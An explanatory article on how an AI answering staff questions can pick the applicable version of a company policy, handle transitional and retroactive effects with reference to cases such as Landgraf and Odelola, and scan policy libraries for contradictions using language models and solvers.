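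An old version can also continue to bind some people after a new one appears, as is happening now with ISO 9001. *What is BS EN ISO 9001:2026*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the 2026 edition as superseding the 2015 one, "which will be withdrawn". But Global ACI has set a three-year transition, and new accredited certificates do not all have to use the 2026 edition until 31 March 2028. An AI that told a company in December 2026 that its 2015 certificate was worthless would be wrong. When a company changes pension terms only for new employees, both versions are likewise in force, and the scope field should record who each one covers.

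A binding rule sometimes names an old edition of another document. The U.S. device regulation takes some definitions from ISO 9000:2015, the vocabulary that accompanies ISO 9001. ISO (2026) has since published a new edition, but eCFR still listed the 2015 one in July 2026, so device makers had to use the older definitions. FDA takes the same approach to ISO 13485. If that standard changes, the agency will consider whether to amend its regulation through the usual procedure. An AI that follows a reference from one policy to another should therefore check whether the reference names a particular version.

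This is consistent with the legal maxim that a later rule prevails over an earlier one, because the maxim applies only when both rules are in force.

### Microsoft's clean-up

Microsoft ran into outdated documents when it built a chat agent to answer employees' questions about IT and human resources. The agent found pages on old internal websites that the company had shut down. Employees had never come across these pages because the sites redirected visitors. Kevin Verdeck, an engineer at the company, said that the AI "surfaced ancient information that we didn't even know was still out there". The agent also read long articles with errors buried in them, and pages that applied to only one region but were not labeled that way.

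Microsoft started by removing the old sites and deleting references to retired programs and policies. It then worked to give all content an owner and a regular update schedule. The human resources department aimed for a single source on each subject. Staff also improved the labels on pages, including codes for policies that apply only in certain countries. The company is considering an agent that would look for outdated references and old processes.

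Microsoft promotes the agent to customers, and its account gives no error rates from before or after the clean-up, so the benefit is hard to judge. The problem clearly arose because redirects hid the old pages from people but left them accessible to the AI.

Other organizations should be careful about copying the deletions. They can delete old websites that have no further use, but they may still need an expired policy to judge a past event. It is better to keep expired policies in an archive that the AI searches only when a question concerns an earlier date.

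### The hotel claim

Version 4 of the expense policy (document B) replaces version 3 (document A) on 1 October 2026, so version 3 has an end date of 30 September. A search for the policy in force on 25 September returns A, with a cap of $250 a night, because B is already approved but not yet in force. The same search for 6 October returns B, with a cap of $220. Neither search returns document E, because it is a draft.

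An AI that always preferred the newest approved version would have told the salesperson on 25 September that the cap was already $220. The date filter avoids that mistake, but the AI still has to decide which date to use, because the salesperson booked the room in September and stayed there in October.

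## Choosing the version for a matter already under way

If the effective and end dates are on file, an AI can find the version of a policy in force on any given day. But some matters begin under one version and finish under the next. Suppose a company pays the full cost of training courses until 30 June and half the cost from 1 July. An employee applies for a course in May, books it in June, attends it in July and claims the cost in August. Finance decides her claim in September. Without a transitional clause, it is unclear whether she should get back all of her money or half.

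### The usual starting point

Lawyers start from the principle that the rule in force when someone acts governs that act. This is fair because people can only follow rules that already exist. But it doesn't settle the training claim, because applying, booking, attending, claiming and deciding are all acts. The company owes the full cost if the booking date counts, but half if the attendance date does. So the AI first has to identify the triggering event, whose date determines which version applies.

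Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, borrows a distinction from legal theory. A rule is in force when it belongs to the current body of law, and applicable when officials must use it to decide a particular case. An expired rule can still be applicable to events that happened while it was in force. A rule can also be in force before it is applicable. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax law that is in force in October but covers only taxable events from January.

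### Retroactive, immediate and prospective effect

A new rule can affect existing matters in different ways. Suppose a company reduces remote work from three days a week to two, starting on 1 July:

- With retroactive effect, the new rule covers completed events. The company could treat a third remote day in May as a breach.
- With immediate effect, it covers existing situations from now on. Everyone has to follow the two-day limit from 1 July, including staff with a three-day arrangement.
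- With prospective effect, it covers only situations that begin after the change. Staff who already have a three-day arrangement keep it.

Courts often use "prospective" more loosely, for any effect that isn't retroactive. Immediate effect is the most difficult, because a matter in progress usually has some completed parts. The employee who booked her course in June had not yet attended it on 1 July, but she had already paid for it.

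### The *Landgraf* test

Barbara Landgraf left her job at a plastic-bag factory in 1986 after a fellow employee repeatedly harassed her. The law at the time did not allow her to recover damages. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, a new civil rights law introduced them and took effect "upon enactment". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Court held that an effective date alone does not extend a law to earlier conduct. It set out a test with two steps:

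1. Check whether the legislature expressly stated which cases the new law covers. If it did, follow that.
2. If it did not, ask whether the law would have retroactive effect. It would if it impaired rights that someone had when they acted, increased their liability for past conduct, or imposed new duties on completed transactions. In that case, the law does not cover earlier events unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

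Landgraf lost because damages would have increased the employer's liability for past conduct. She argued that applying the law to earlier cases would serve its purpose better. The Court accepted that this is often true but held that it wasn't enough, because legislators compromise and rarely pursue a single goal. Similarly, an AI shouldn't apply a lower spending cap to old expenses merely because the company wants to save money.

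The Court acknowledged that people will disagree about hard cases, and recommended considering fair notice, reasonable reliance and settled expectations. In one of its clearest examples of retroactivity, a federal agency issued cost limits in 1984 and used them to recover money it had paid hospitals for earlier services. A company would do much the same if it lowered its meal cap in July and asked staff to repay part of what it had reimbursed them for June dinners.

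### Substance and procedure

New procedural rules usually apply at once, even to past events, because they govern how someone handles a dispute rather than the conduct behind it. *Landgraf* discusses an earlier case in which a housing authority had started to evict a tenant before a new rule required it to give reasons and let her respond. The rule applied to her eviction because she had not yet moved out, and it did not change either side's duties under the lease.

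By the same reasoning, a company can require its new claim form for a trip taken under the old policy. But some procedural changes affect what people receive. If a company shortens the deadline for claims from 90 days to 30 and applies it immediately, an employee who traveled 60 days ago and hasn't yet filed a claim loses the whole payment. An AI should treat that change as substantive.

### Accrued rights

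Under section 16 of the UK's *Interpretation Act 1978*, repealing a statute does not affect any right or liability "acquired, accrued or incurred" under it, unless a contrary intention appears. Penalties for offences committed before the repeal also remain in place.

It can be hard to tell when a right has accrued. *Odelola v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2009), a House of Lords case, concerned a Nigerian surgeon who applied in January 2006 to stay in Britain as a postgraduate doctor. In April, before officials decided her case, a new rule with no transitional clause limited this route to doctors with UK degrees. The Lords held that the new rule applied, because the immigration rules set out how a minister intends to use a discretion, and applying had not given the surgeon a right to a decision under the old ones.

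Lord Brown contrasted this with a case about a disability benefit. Parliament had repealed the benefit before a man claimed it, but he was still entitled to it because he had already met the conditions for a definite payment and only had to make the claim.

This contrast helps with company policies. "Staff may claim up to $60 for dinner" provides for a definite payment, so an employee plausibly gains the right to it when they pay for dinner. "Managers may grant sabbaticals" leaves the decision open, so a new version can reasonably apply to pending requests.

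However, Lord Hoffmann warned that arguments about "vested" rights are usually circular, because people apply the label to whatever they have decided to protect. A more useful test is what someone did under the old rule and what they would now lose. The surgeon had paid a £335 fee for an application that the change caused to fail, and the Lords said the minister should return it. A company that applies a new rule to pending requests can likewise refund what people spent on making them.

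### Employee handbooks

US courts disagree about how freely an employer can withdraw a promise in its policies. In 1986, Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised its managers job security for as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It warned them in January 1990 that the policy might not last, announced in October 1991 that it would end, and ended it on 1 April 1992. A majority of the California Supreme Court allowed this in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), holding that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it does so after a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice, and doesn't interfere with vested benefits such as pensions.

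Three of the seven judges dissented, pointing out that the policy stated when it could end and that Pacific Bell had conceded that this condition was not met. Although the dissenters lost, an AI should check whether the organization promised in the old version to keep it for a certain time, and look for a transitional clause in the new one.

The Arizona Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Demasse v. ITT Corp.* (1999), which *Asmus* describes. ITT stated in its handbook that it would lay off junior employees first. The company changed the criterion to performance and laid off the plaintiffs ten days after the new policy took effect. The court held that once such a term becomes part of the employment contract, the employer needs the employees' agreement to change it, and that continuing to work does not count as agreement. *Asmus* calls this the minority rule among US states.

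Both cases concern job security. The trade publication HR Daily Advisor suggests that the reasoning in *Asmus* may extend to severance, discipline and leave. An AI handling such policies should know which state's law applies and record when the company told staff about a change.

### Customer terms and disciplinary rules

For customer terms, the purchase is usually the best triggering event because that is when the customer commits money. If a shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, someone who bought a coat the week before the change should still have 60 days. *Landgraf* notes that the Court has applied its presumption against retroactivity most often to contract and property rights, where people need predictability. Subscriptions are harder because each renewal can count as a new purchase, though the contract may say whether new terms apply at renewal.

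In disciplinary cases, the AI should judge the conduct by the rules in force when it happened. If a company bans personal use of its vans from 1 March, a trip in February is not a breach. The hearing can follow the current procedure, particularly if it gives the employee more protection.

Choosing which version sets the penalty is less straightforward. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* explains that in some legal systems, a milder criminal law also applies to earlier offences. The UK *Interpretation Act* instead keeps the old penalty by default. If a company has reduced a penalty since the breach, the AI should tell the person deciding the case about both versions.

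### Running cases in workflow systems

Workflow systems are programs that take each case, such as an order or a loan application, through a series of steps. Their designers have long had to decide what to do with unfinished cases when a process changes. Casati, Ceri and colleagues (1996), in *Workflow Evolution*, noted that simple solutions often lose all the work done so far or miss the benefits of the change. There are three basic options:

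| Option | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finish under the old version | People can rely on the process they started with | The old version stays in use until the slowest case ends |
| Move to the new version | Every case benefits from the change | A case may have no equivalent place in the new process |
| Restart under the new version | The case goes through every new step | People repeat work and may miss deadlines |

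In Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, the manual for one workflow product, "pinned" cases finish on one version and "auto-upgrade" cases move to the new one. Long pinned cases can keep a company from retiring an old version. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* therefore describes a compromise in which a case that runs for months or years changes version only at natural breaks.

Moving a case to a new process is risky when the steps differ. Suppose a company adds a legal review before a manager approves each contract. A contract that the manager has already approved without the review doesn't match any stage of the new process. *A Structural Approach to Dynamic Migration in Petri Net Models* (2020) describes keeping such a case on the old process until it reaches a point where it can safely move. But *LTL-based Verification of Reconfigurable Workflows* (2016) points out that delaying or aborting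 large numbers of orders is impractical. The company may prefer to send the contract for a late review.

A matter can follow one version of the process and a different version of the policy. For example, an expense claim can move to new software with new approval steps while the old spending cap still limits the payment. An AI should record both versions, or a software upgrade could change what people receive without anyone deciding that it should.

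### Language models prefer the newer rule

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models on Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. Given the facts of each case, the models had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version. All nine scored above 70% when the new code governed and below 25% when the older law did. Between 69% and 94% of their errors came from citing the new code instead of the older law.

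All the models scored above 80% on a separate quiz about the rules for when each law applies. A short reminder to consider the timing of events and retroactivity helped many of them, although it did not give the answer. With the reminder, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting rose from 23.7% to 41.6% on the older-law cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 1.4% to 11.3%.

The test covers one country's law, and newer models may do better. It also marked an answer wrong if the model chose the wrong provision, so not every failure was about dates. Still, adding such a reminder to an AI's instructions takes almost no effort. It is safer to have the AI list the dates and name the triggering event before it looks at either version's figures.

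### Transitional clauses

A transitional clause can prevent most of these problems if the AI finds it. Bae wrote a program that decided whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized, and compared its results with the companies' own disclosures. One transitional clause let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding this clause to the program raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90% for 2015 to 2017. The clause was in an addendum, so a search of the main text alone would have missed it.

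The clause was also unclear about what happened when it expired. Some firms might have lost their status at once, or they might have received a further three-year grace period. The disclosures fit the first reading in 130 of the 189 cases where it made a difference. A good clause therefore names the triggering event and, if it is temporary, explains what happens afterwards. Three models cover most needs:

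- **Old rule for earlier commitments:** "Version 5 applies to courses booked on or after 1 July 2027. Version 4 continues to apply to courses booked before that date, even if they take place later."
- **New rule for all pending requests:** "Version 5 applies to every request decided on or after 1 July 2027, including requests received earlier. It does not change decisions already made."
- **Old rule for a limited time:** "Remote-work arrangements approved under version 4 continue until 31 December 2027. From 1 January 2028, version 5 applies to them in full, with no further grace period."

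The first clause suits policies under which people spend money in advance, the second suits discretionary decisions, and the third suits continuing arrangements that people need time to change.

### A procedure for an AI

1. Look for a transitional clause in the new version, its annexes and the notice announcing it. Check any general policy on rule changes, and whether the old version promised to last for a certain time. If a clause covers the case, follow it.
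2. List the dates and identify the triggering event. If every relevant date falls under one version, use that version. Otherwise, start with what the rule regulates. A limit on what staff may book suggests the booking date, while a rule about claim forms suggests the date of the claim.
3. Ask who relied on the old rule. Find out whether they committed money, whether they could still have canceled, and whether the company had told them about the change.
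4. Choose. Keep the old version if the new one would take away an earned benefit or add a burden to a completed act. Use the new version for procedure and for open discretionary decisions. If the new version is more generous, ask the policy owner before extending it to earlier events.
5. Say which version was used and why, for example: "I applied version 4 because you booked the course on 12 June, before version 5 took effect."

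The explanation in the last step lets the employee challenge the choice. The AI should also tell the policy owner that the clause is missing, since other people will probably have the same problem.

### The hotel claim

Because version 4 has no transitional clause, the company pays $500 if the triggering event is the booking and $440 if it is the stay.

Both caps are set per night, which favors using the version in force during the stay. But the salesperson could not get a refund, so the cost was fixed on 20 September, when the cap was still $250. Applying version 4 would cut the reimbursement by $60 for an expense the salesperson could no longer avoid. The version in force at booking is therefore the better choice, which makes the provisional answer $500.

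The case for $500 would be weaker if the company had announced the new cap to staff before 20 September, because the salesperson could then have looked for a cheaper room. It would also be weaker if the booking were refundable. The AI should check for an announcement, state that it used version 3 because of the booking date, and ask the finance director to confirm that choice.

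## Searching a policy library for contradictions

Once an AI has set aside non-binding documents and versions that don't apply, it can look for contradictions among the remaining rules. To handle one expense claim, it only has to compare a few passages. But an organization will usually want to find contradictions before they affect anyone, which means searching the whole library.

### Why this is a search problem

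A contradiction involves two passages, so a full search must compare every pair, and a library of n passages contains n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, worked with a U.S. police department and used software to split its roughly 84 policy documents into 19,737 passages, which make about 195 million pairs. A person who checked one pair every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 270 years to check them all.

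Language models are faster, but using one to check every pair would be expensive. One of the researchers' scans cost about a quarter of a cent per pair, and at that rate checking every pair would cost around $520,000. Practical methods therefore have a model closely examine only a small share of the pairs, and they miss any contradictions in the rest.

Human review isn't a dependable alternative. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) planted contradictions in synthetic legal documents for a fictional aerospace company, and human reviewers detected them in only 43% of cases.

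### Comparing two passages

The basic step in most methods is to take two passages and label the relation between them. Researchers call this natural language inference, and it has three standard labels. Take the rule "visitors must sign in at reception":

- "Visitors do not need to sign in" is a contradiction, because the two statements cannot both be true.
- "Visitors who come on a Monday must sign in at reception" is an entailment, because it follows from the rule.
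- "Visitors may use the car park" is neutral.

Baker and colleagues adapted these labels to what a policy reviewer does next. They call a contradiction a conflict, and they call two passages redundant if each entails the other, so the department could delete one without losing a requirement. They split neutral pairs into similar ones, where someone revising one passage would need to read the other, and unrelated ones.

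Two measures describe how well a method works. Recall is the share of the real conflicts that it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Mantravadi and colleagues compared a small model trained for inference, GPT-4o (2024), and a combination that weighted each model's answer by its confidence:

| Method | Recall, same document | Precision, same document | Recall, two documents | Precision, two documents |
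|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference model | 82% | 37% | 67% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 74% | 88% | 32% |
| Combination | 90% | 90% | 77% | 66% |

Contradictions between documents were harder to identify, and they matter more to an organization whose departments write their policies separately. The test used only 50 documents, and a language model wrote the contradictions, so real ones may be less clear-cut.

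*Clash-of-Leges*, by Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi, used real conflicts from rulings of Italy's Constitutional Court. Its pairs without a conflict came from challenges that the court had rejected, which made the test harder. In Italian, 89% of the conflicts GPT-4o reported were real, but it found only 41% of all the real conflicts, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) found 38%. Much smaller models did better after training on about 1,000 labeled pairs. One version of Llama 3 found 65% of the conflicts, and 84% of those it reported were real. Few organizations have that many labeled examples of their own.

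Other models raise too many false alarms. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws such as inconsistencies and missing clauses in contracts, then asked four models from 2024 and 2025 whether each contract had a flaw. On one set of commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90% of the flawed ones, but only about half of the contracts it flagged were flawed. Its overall accuracy was about 48%, no better than chance. The other three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, caught fewer.

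These models are old, and newer ones judge pairs of police rules much better. But the tests show that a model can miss real contradictions or report false ones, so an organization should measure both recall and precision on its own documents before trusting a scan.

### Two ways to find the pairs

Policy Central, the system that Baker and colleagues are piloting with the police department, searches for pairs in two ways. The first is to retrieve and then judge:

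1. Software turns every passage into a vector, as in ordinary retrieval.
2. For each passage, it finds the 20 most similar passages in the library and drops those with a similarity below 0.75.
3. A language model labels each remaining pair and gives a one-sentence reason.

The second is to screen and then confirm. It doesn't use similarity at all, but compares every part of one document with every part of another:

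1. When the department adds a document, a cheap model (Claude Haiku) rewrites it as a list of single-sentence requirements.
2. The cheap model reads this list alongside each section of the other document, and flags every requirement that might be related to the section.
3. A stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) rereads each flagged pair and confirms, changes or drops the label.

The researchers told the cheap model to include a pair when in doubt, because a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false alarm but never sees a conflict that the cheap model left out.

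### How well Policy Central worked

Baker and colleagues tested both methods on 302 pairs of real passages from the department's policies. The pairs consisted of 26 conflicts, 57 redundant pairs, 44 similar pairs and 175 unrelated ones. Recall on the conflicts depended heavily on whether the system had to find the pair itself:

| Test | Retrieve, then judge | Screen, then confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers supply the pair | 73.1% | 88.5% |
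| The system has to find the pair | 41.8% | 61.5% |

The researchers did not measure the 41.8% directly. They multiplied the recall of the two steps:

57.1% (search finds the other passage) × 73.1% (model labels the pair correctly) = 41.8%

This assumes that the two steps fail independently. If pairs that are hard to find are also hard to judge, the true figure would be different. The first number comes from only 14 conflicts, and a pair counts as found if the second passage is among the ten most similar to the first. The working system also applies the 0.75 cut-off, so it may find fewer.

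The 61.5% was measured directly. Of the 26 conflicts, the cheap model dropped six and the stronger model mislabeled four, leaving 16. Because there were so few conflicts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 43% to 78%.

Better models barely improved the first method. The researchers tried eight models as the judge, and total recall across conflicts, redundant pairs and similar pairs stayed between 46% and 57%. They also tried keyword search and more search results, but neither helped. In the second method, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with the more powerful Opus 4.8 cut conflict recall on supplied pairs from 88.5% to 42.3%, probably in part because the researchers had written the instructions for Sonnet. An organization that changes models should therefore repeat its tests.

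Some of the largest gains came from fixing ordinary software faults. In the first full run of screening and confirming, 67 of the 127 related pairs never reached a model because the software had overwritten some passages, dropped short ones and cut off long batches. Fixing this raised total recall from 26% to 35%, and giving the cheap model shorter lists of requirements raised it to 45%. When a conflict is missed, it is therefore worth checking that both passages are in the index before blaming the model.

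Both methods are cheap. Retrieving and judging pairs took five minutes and cost about $13 for the whole library, because it examined only 4,807 pairs. Screening one procedure against a 100-section document took 42 seconds and cost $0.41. The researchers estimate that screening one procedure against the whole library would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80.

The labels are the weakest part of the study. One model extracted claims from the documents, and software paired them by shared terms. A second model labeled the pairs, a third challenged the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. At least one label looks doubtful, because the researchers treat a 20-hour minimum and a 16-hour minimum as contradictory when an officer who completes 20 hours would seem to satisfy both. They also tuned the system on the same 302 pairs they used to test it, so its recall on new documents is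 probably lower.

### Contradictions that share few words

Similarity search easily finds contradictory passages that are worded almost identically, like those in Yadav's tests. In the police library, the passages with the 20-hour and 16-hour minimums were each other's closest match.

Rules from different departments can contradict each other without looking alike. One police rule barred narcotics officers from wearing uniform off duty, while another required officers to wear it on extra-duty jobs, which are paid police work outside normal hours. A narcotics officer who takes such a job cannot follow both. But neither rule was among the 20 passages most similar to the other, because the first belongs with rules on undercover work and the second with rules on outside employment.

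These two rules both mention uniforms, but a company's rules can easily conflict without sharing a term. The test contained no such conflicts because the software paired claims by shared terms. Suppose one rule bars temporary staff from the billing system, and another requires whoever answers a refund call to credit the customer before hanging up. If crediting a customer requires the billing system, a temporary worker who takes the call has to break one of the rules. Similarity search would probably do even worse on pairs like this.

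### Turning rules into logic

Another approach is to rewrite each rule as a condition and an action, then check the rules with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true at once. Engineers check the requirements for software and machinery this way before building anything.

Suppose one travel rule requires economy class for contractors, and another requires business class on flights over eight hours. The solver looks for a trip that meets both conditions and finds a contractor on a nine-hour flight. Since no ticket can be in both classes, the rules conflict. In general, for two rules with conditions C₁ and C₂ and actions A₁ and A₂, there is a conflict if:

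C₁ and C₂ can both hold, and A₁ and A₂ are incompatible

To identify which of Ross's three types the conflict is, the solver also tests whether C₁ can hold without C₂ and whether C₂ can hold without C₁. If neither is possible, the conflict is total-total. If only one is possible, it is total-partial. If both are possible, it is an intersection. The contractor example is an intersection because some contractors take short flights and some employees take long ones.

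In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) applied this method to 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. DeepSeek-V3.1 language models translated the recommendations into rules, and the Z3 solver compared them. The system found 89.8% of the conflicts in the test, with a precision of 82.6%. GPT-5 (2025), the best of four language models tested without a solver, found 18.6%.

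The test favors the solver because the researchers built it from their own system's output and had experts correct the labels. The test therefore could not include any conflict the system did not detect. GPT-5's score is surprisingly low given how well models judged the police rules, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers set up the task.

Translating the text into rules is the weak point. An expert checked 565 rules and found 80.1% correct. More than half of the errors came from lost context, such as a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) that became a rule for all patients. Similarly, if a company policy lists a $320 hotel limit under the heading "Trade fairs" and the software ignores the heading, the solver will report a conflict with every other hotel limit.

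A solver also works only from the facts it is given, so it would miss the conflict about refund calls unless those facts include that crediting a customer requires the billing system. Formal rules can also help an AI work out which rule prevails, but a scan only needs to find that two rules conflict.

### Conflicts that depend on the facts

Of the 2,594 conflicts that Xie and Du found, 2,442 (94%) arise only for patients with two conditions at once, although the study's abstract gives 90.6%. For example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with diabetes and reduced kidney function, while another excludes it for people with symptoms of low blood pressure. Many of these conflicts may disappear on a fair reading, since a doctor would probably treat the blood pressure warning as a limit on the recommendation.

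Legal philosophers disagree about whether anyone can find such conflicts in advance. Riccardo Guastini separates conflicts in the abstract, which a reader can find in the texts, from conflicts in the concrete, which appear only when someone applies the rules to a case. For example, one rule might say that citizens must pay tax and another that unemployed people need not. Citizenship and unemployment are unrelated ideas, so on this view the texts are consistent, and the conflict appears only when someone applies both rules to an unemployed citizen.

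Chiassoni (2024), in *Una teoría de las antinomias constitucionales para uso de operadores jurídicos garantistas*, derives conflicts from the rules themselves. Suppose one rule permits citizens to criticize the government and another forbids self-employed farmers to do so. The first implies that citizens who are self-employed farmers may criticize it, and the second implies that they may not. The rules conflict if someone could be both, even if nobody is. Sardo (2018), in *Let's Talk about Antinomies*, similarly argues that even standard examples of conflicts in particular instances can be restated as conflicts between general cases.

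For policy scans, Chiassoni's view is the more useful one. Xie and Du's solver found its overlaps without using patient records, so at least some fact-dependent conflicts can be found from the texts alone. But the texts show only that an overlap is possible, not how often it happens. Almost any two duties that take time could conflict. For example, an engineer may have to attend a safety briefing on Monday morning and also reach a client within two hours of a breakdown. A list of every such possibility would be too long to use. It would be better to check the organization's records for how many people or cases meet the conditions for both duties, and start with the most common overlaps.

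Some conflicts depend on causes and effects that no policy mentions. Chiassoni thinks strictly logical contradictions are rare in constitutional law and that one rule more often undermines another's purpose. In one of his examples, the state must protect citizens' health, but a law lets steelworks leave their coal stores uncovered. Only evidence about pollution reveals the problem. Similarly, a company may require staff to answer every complaint within a day and also ban overtime. Whether staff can do both depends on how many complaints arrive, so the company is more likely to learn of the problem from missed deadlines than from scanning its policies.

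### How many false alarms to expect

When the researchers supplied the pairs, Policy Central's screening method labeled 57 of them as conflicts. Of these, 23 were conflicts and 34 were not, a precision of 40.4%. About 9% of the test pairs were conflicts, far more than in a real library. Precision, unlike recall, falls as conflicts become rarer. Baker and colleagues calculate that it would fall to about 6% if conflicts were ten times rarer.

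The table shows what a reviewer would face in 10,000 pairs if the system still found 88.5% of the conflicts and raised a false alarm on 12.3% of the other pairs (34 of 276).

| Share of pairs that conflict | Conflicts found | False alarms | False alarms per conflict found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6%, as in the test | 762 | 1,126 | 1.5 |
| 0.86% | 76 | 1,221 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,231 | 139 |

At two minutes per alarm, the reviewer in the last row would spend about 41 hours to find nine conflicts. The false-alarm rate in a real library may be lower, because the researchers chose many of the test pairs for their similar topics, and most pairs in a library are plainly unrelated. But even if a model were cheap enough to check every pair in the police library, a rate of just one in a thousand would produce about 195,000 false alarms, far too many for people to review.

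An organization can reduce false alarms before the scan starts by leaving out non-binding documents and removing exact copies. If copies remain, the same conflict appears once for each copy. In the police test, 33 of the 57 redundant pairs were exact copies.

The instructions to the model also matter. Baker and colleagues tell the judging model to label two rules a conflict only if it can name a specific situation in which the same officer cannot comply with both. The situation it names also gives the reviewer something concrete to check. However, when they made the model follow a fixed series of reasoning steps before choosing a label, precision on conflicts fell from 44.4% to 30.4%.

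### When to scan

The best time to scan for contradictions is before adopting a policy, while its author can still change the wording. Italiani and colleagues point out that people who draft laws already consult experts to avoid contradicting existing statutes. A company can compare each draft with the whole library, or at least with related policies. At Policy Central's prices, comparing a short draft with one or two documents costs less than $2.

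The second occasion is after each revision, because a change that resolves one conflict can create another. Similarity search is awkward for repeated checks because editing a passage changes which other passages are most similar to it, so an unresolved conflict can drop out of the results. Baker and colleagues therefore use screening and confirming instead. Keeping a list of known conflicts and rechecking those pairs directly also helps.

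An organization should also scan its library before giving it to an AI that answers questions. Xie and Du argue that logical checks have to come before retrieval. If a search returns only one of two contradictory rules, the model has no way to notice the contradiction, however well it reasons. Two employees who word the same question differently could then get opposite answers. (Whether models notice a contradiction when both rules are in front of them is a separate problem.)

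A policy library can still contain contradictions after a scan finds none. Policy Central missed ten of the 26 conflicts when it had to find them, and its developers tell police departments to use it alongside their own review. A scan for contradictions also doesn't look for missing rules or vague terms, which need a separate audit. When the AI finds a likely conflict, it should send the policy owner both passages and an example of a case where they contradict each other, and leave any edits to the owner.

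### The hotel claim

A scan before the company adopted version 4 would probably have paired that version's $220 cap with the sales team's $320 limit, since both concern nightly hotel costs. The finance director could then have approved the addendum or withdrawn it. Similarity search would be less likely to connect the addendum with document F, the rule on policies, because F doesn't mention hotels. But the addendum has no force because of F, so an AI should compare every team document with the rule on policies, whatever the search returns.

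For this claim, the AI has set aside C, D and E, and has chosen version 3 over version 4. The remaining rules, A and F, don't contradict each other, so the provisional answer is still $500. If the finance director's approval for C is found, the AI will have to decide between a cap of $250 and a limit of $320.

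## Reading two rules together and applying the legal maxims

When two valid rules seem to require different answers, the AI should first look for a reasonable reading that lets people follow both. If there is none, it can use three legal maxims: higher over lower, specific over general, and later over earlier. Lawyers have used these maxims for centuries but still disagree about how they work and which one wins when they conflict. An AI needs to know the reason for each maxim so that it can recognize cases where the reason doesn't hold.

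### Harmonization

Sometimes one rule makes the other more precise. Suppose a policy requires staff to report lost laptops "promptly", and an IT procedure gives them 24 hours. The procedure clarifies what "promptly" means, so both rules apply.

Some conflicts disappear when the AI considers what each rule is for. Suppose a security policy forbids staff to send client files outside the company, while a project handbook requires them to send each client its files when the work ends. The two rules conflict if taken literally, but the security policy exists to keep clients' information from other people. Sending a client its own files is consistent with that purpose, so on this reading staff can follow both rules.

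The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). A 1934 law gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that deals with tribes. In 1972, Congress banned racial discrimination in most federal employment, and non-Indian employees argued that the ban had repealed the preference. The Court compared the purposes of the two laws and concluded that any conflict was "more apparent than real". Congress had created the preference to give tribes more control over an agency that governed much of their lives, and it had passed the ban to stop discrimination against minorities.

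It also found evidence that Congress had not meant to end the preference. Congress had kept exemptions for similar preferences by private employers on or near reservations, and three months after the ban it created two new preferences for Native Americans in teacher training. An AI can look for the same kind of evidence in a company's records. If the policy owner approved a similar exception just after issuing a general ban, the owner probably didn't intend the ban to cancel the older exceptions.

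But harmonization can go too far. Guarinoni points out in *Después, mas alto y excepcional* that an interpreter can always deny a conflict by claiming that the two rules cover different cases. According to Cardoso's *O direito como sistema* (2011), the Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio regarded such corrective readings as a milder form of discarding a rule. Suppose a policy bans alcohol at "all company events" and a social guide allows wine at the summer party. Deciding that the party isn't an event would rewrite the ban. An AI should accept only readings that an employee could reasonably have taken from the text, and otherwise treat the rules as conflicting.

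### Higher over lower

A lower authority usually gets its power to make rules from a higher one. If a board lets the finance director set spending rules, and the director lets department heads add details, a department head can't use that power to undo the board's limits. A rule's rank depends on who issued it and with what power, so a department manual ranks below a board resolution even if the manual is longer and more firmly worded.

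Sometimes neither rule outranks the other. The International Law Commission notes that the main sources of international law (treaties, custom and general principles) do not form a hierarchy. Two department heads may also have equal authority, and then this maxim doesn't help.

Mathieu Carpentier argues in *Die Reine Rechtslehre auf dem Prüfstand*, edited by Jestaedt, Poscher and Kammerhofer (2020), that the maxims only direct officials not to apply the losing rule, and that removing it from the legal system requires a separate power. This departs from the usual view that the higher rule invalidates the lower one. In international law, a conflict can have either effect. According to the Commission, a rule is void if it conflicts with a fundamental norm, such as the ban on slavery, but if it conflicts with the United Nations Charter it is only inapplicable, and only to the extent of the conflict.

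When a higher-ranking policy overrides a rule, an AI should normally stop applying the rule but leave its text in place. Suppose company policy limits shifts to 12 hours, and a warehouse manual allows 14 and also sets the break times. The AI should stop applying the 14-hour limit, keep using the break times, and tell the manual's owner about the conflict, because it has no authority to delete the rule itself.

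### Specific over general

The International Law Commission gives several reasons for preferring the specific rule: it often takes better account of the circumstances, produces a fairer result and reflects what people intended. Dzierżon's *Conflict-of-law Rules in Use in Case of a Conflict of Singular Decrees* gives a related reason from church law, the assumption that authorities pay more attention to a decree the more particular it is.

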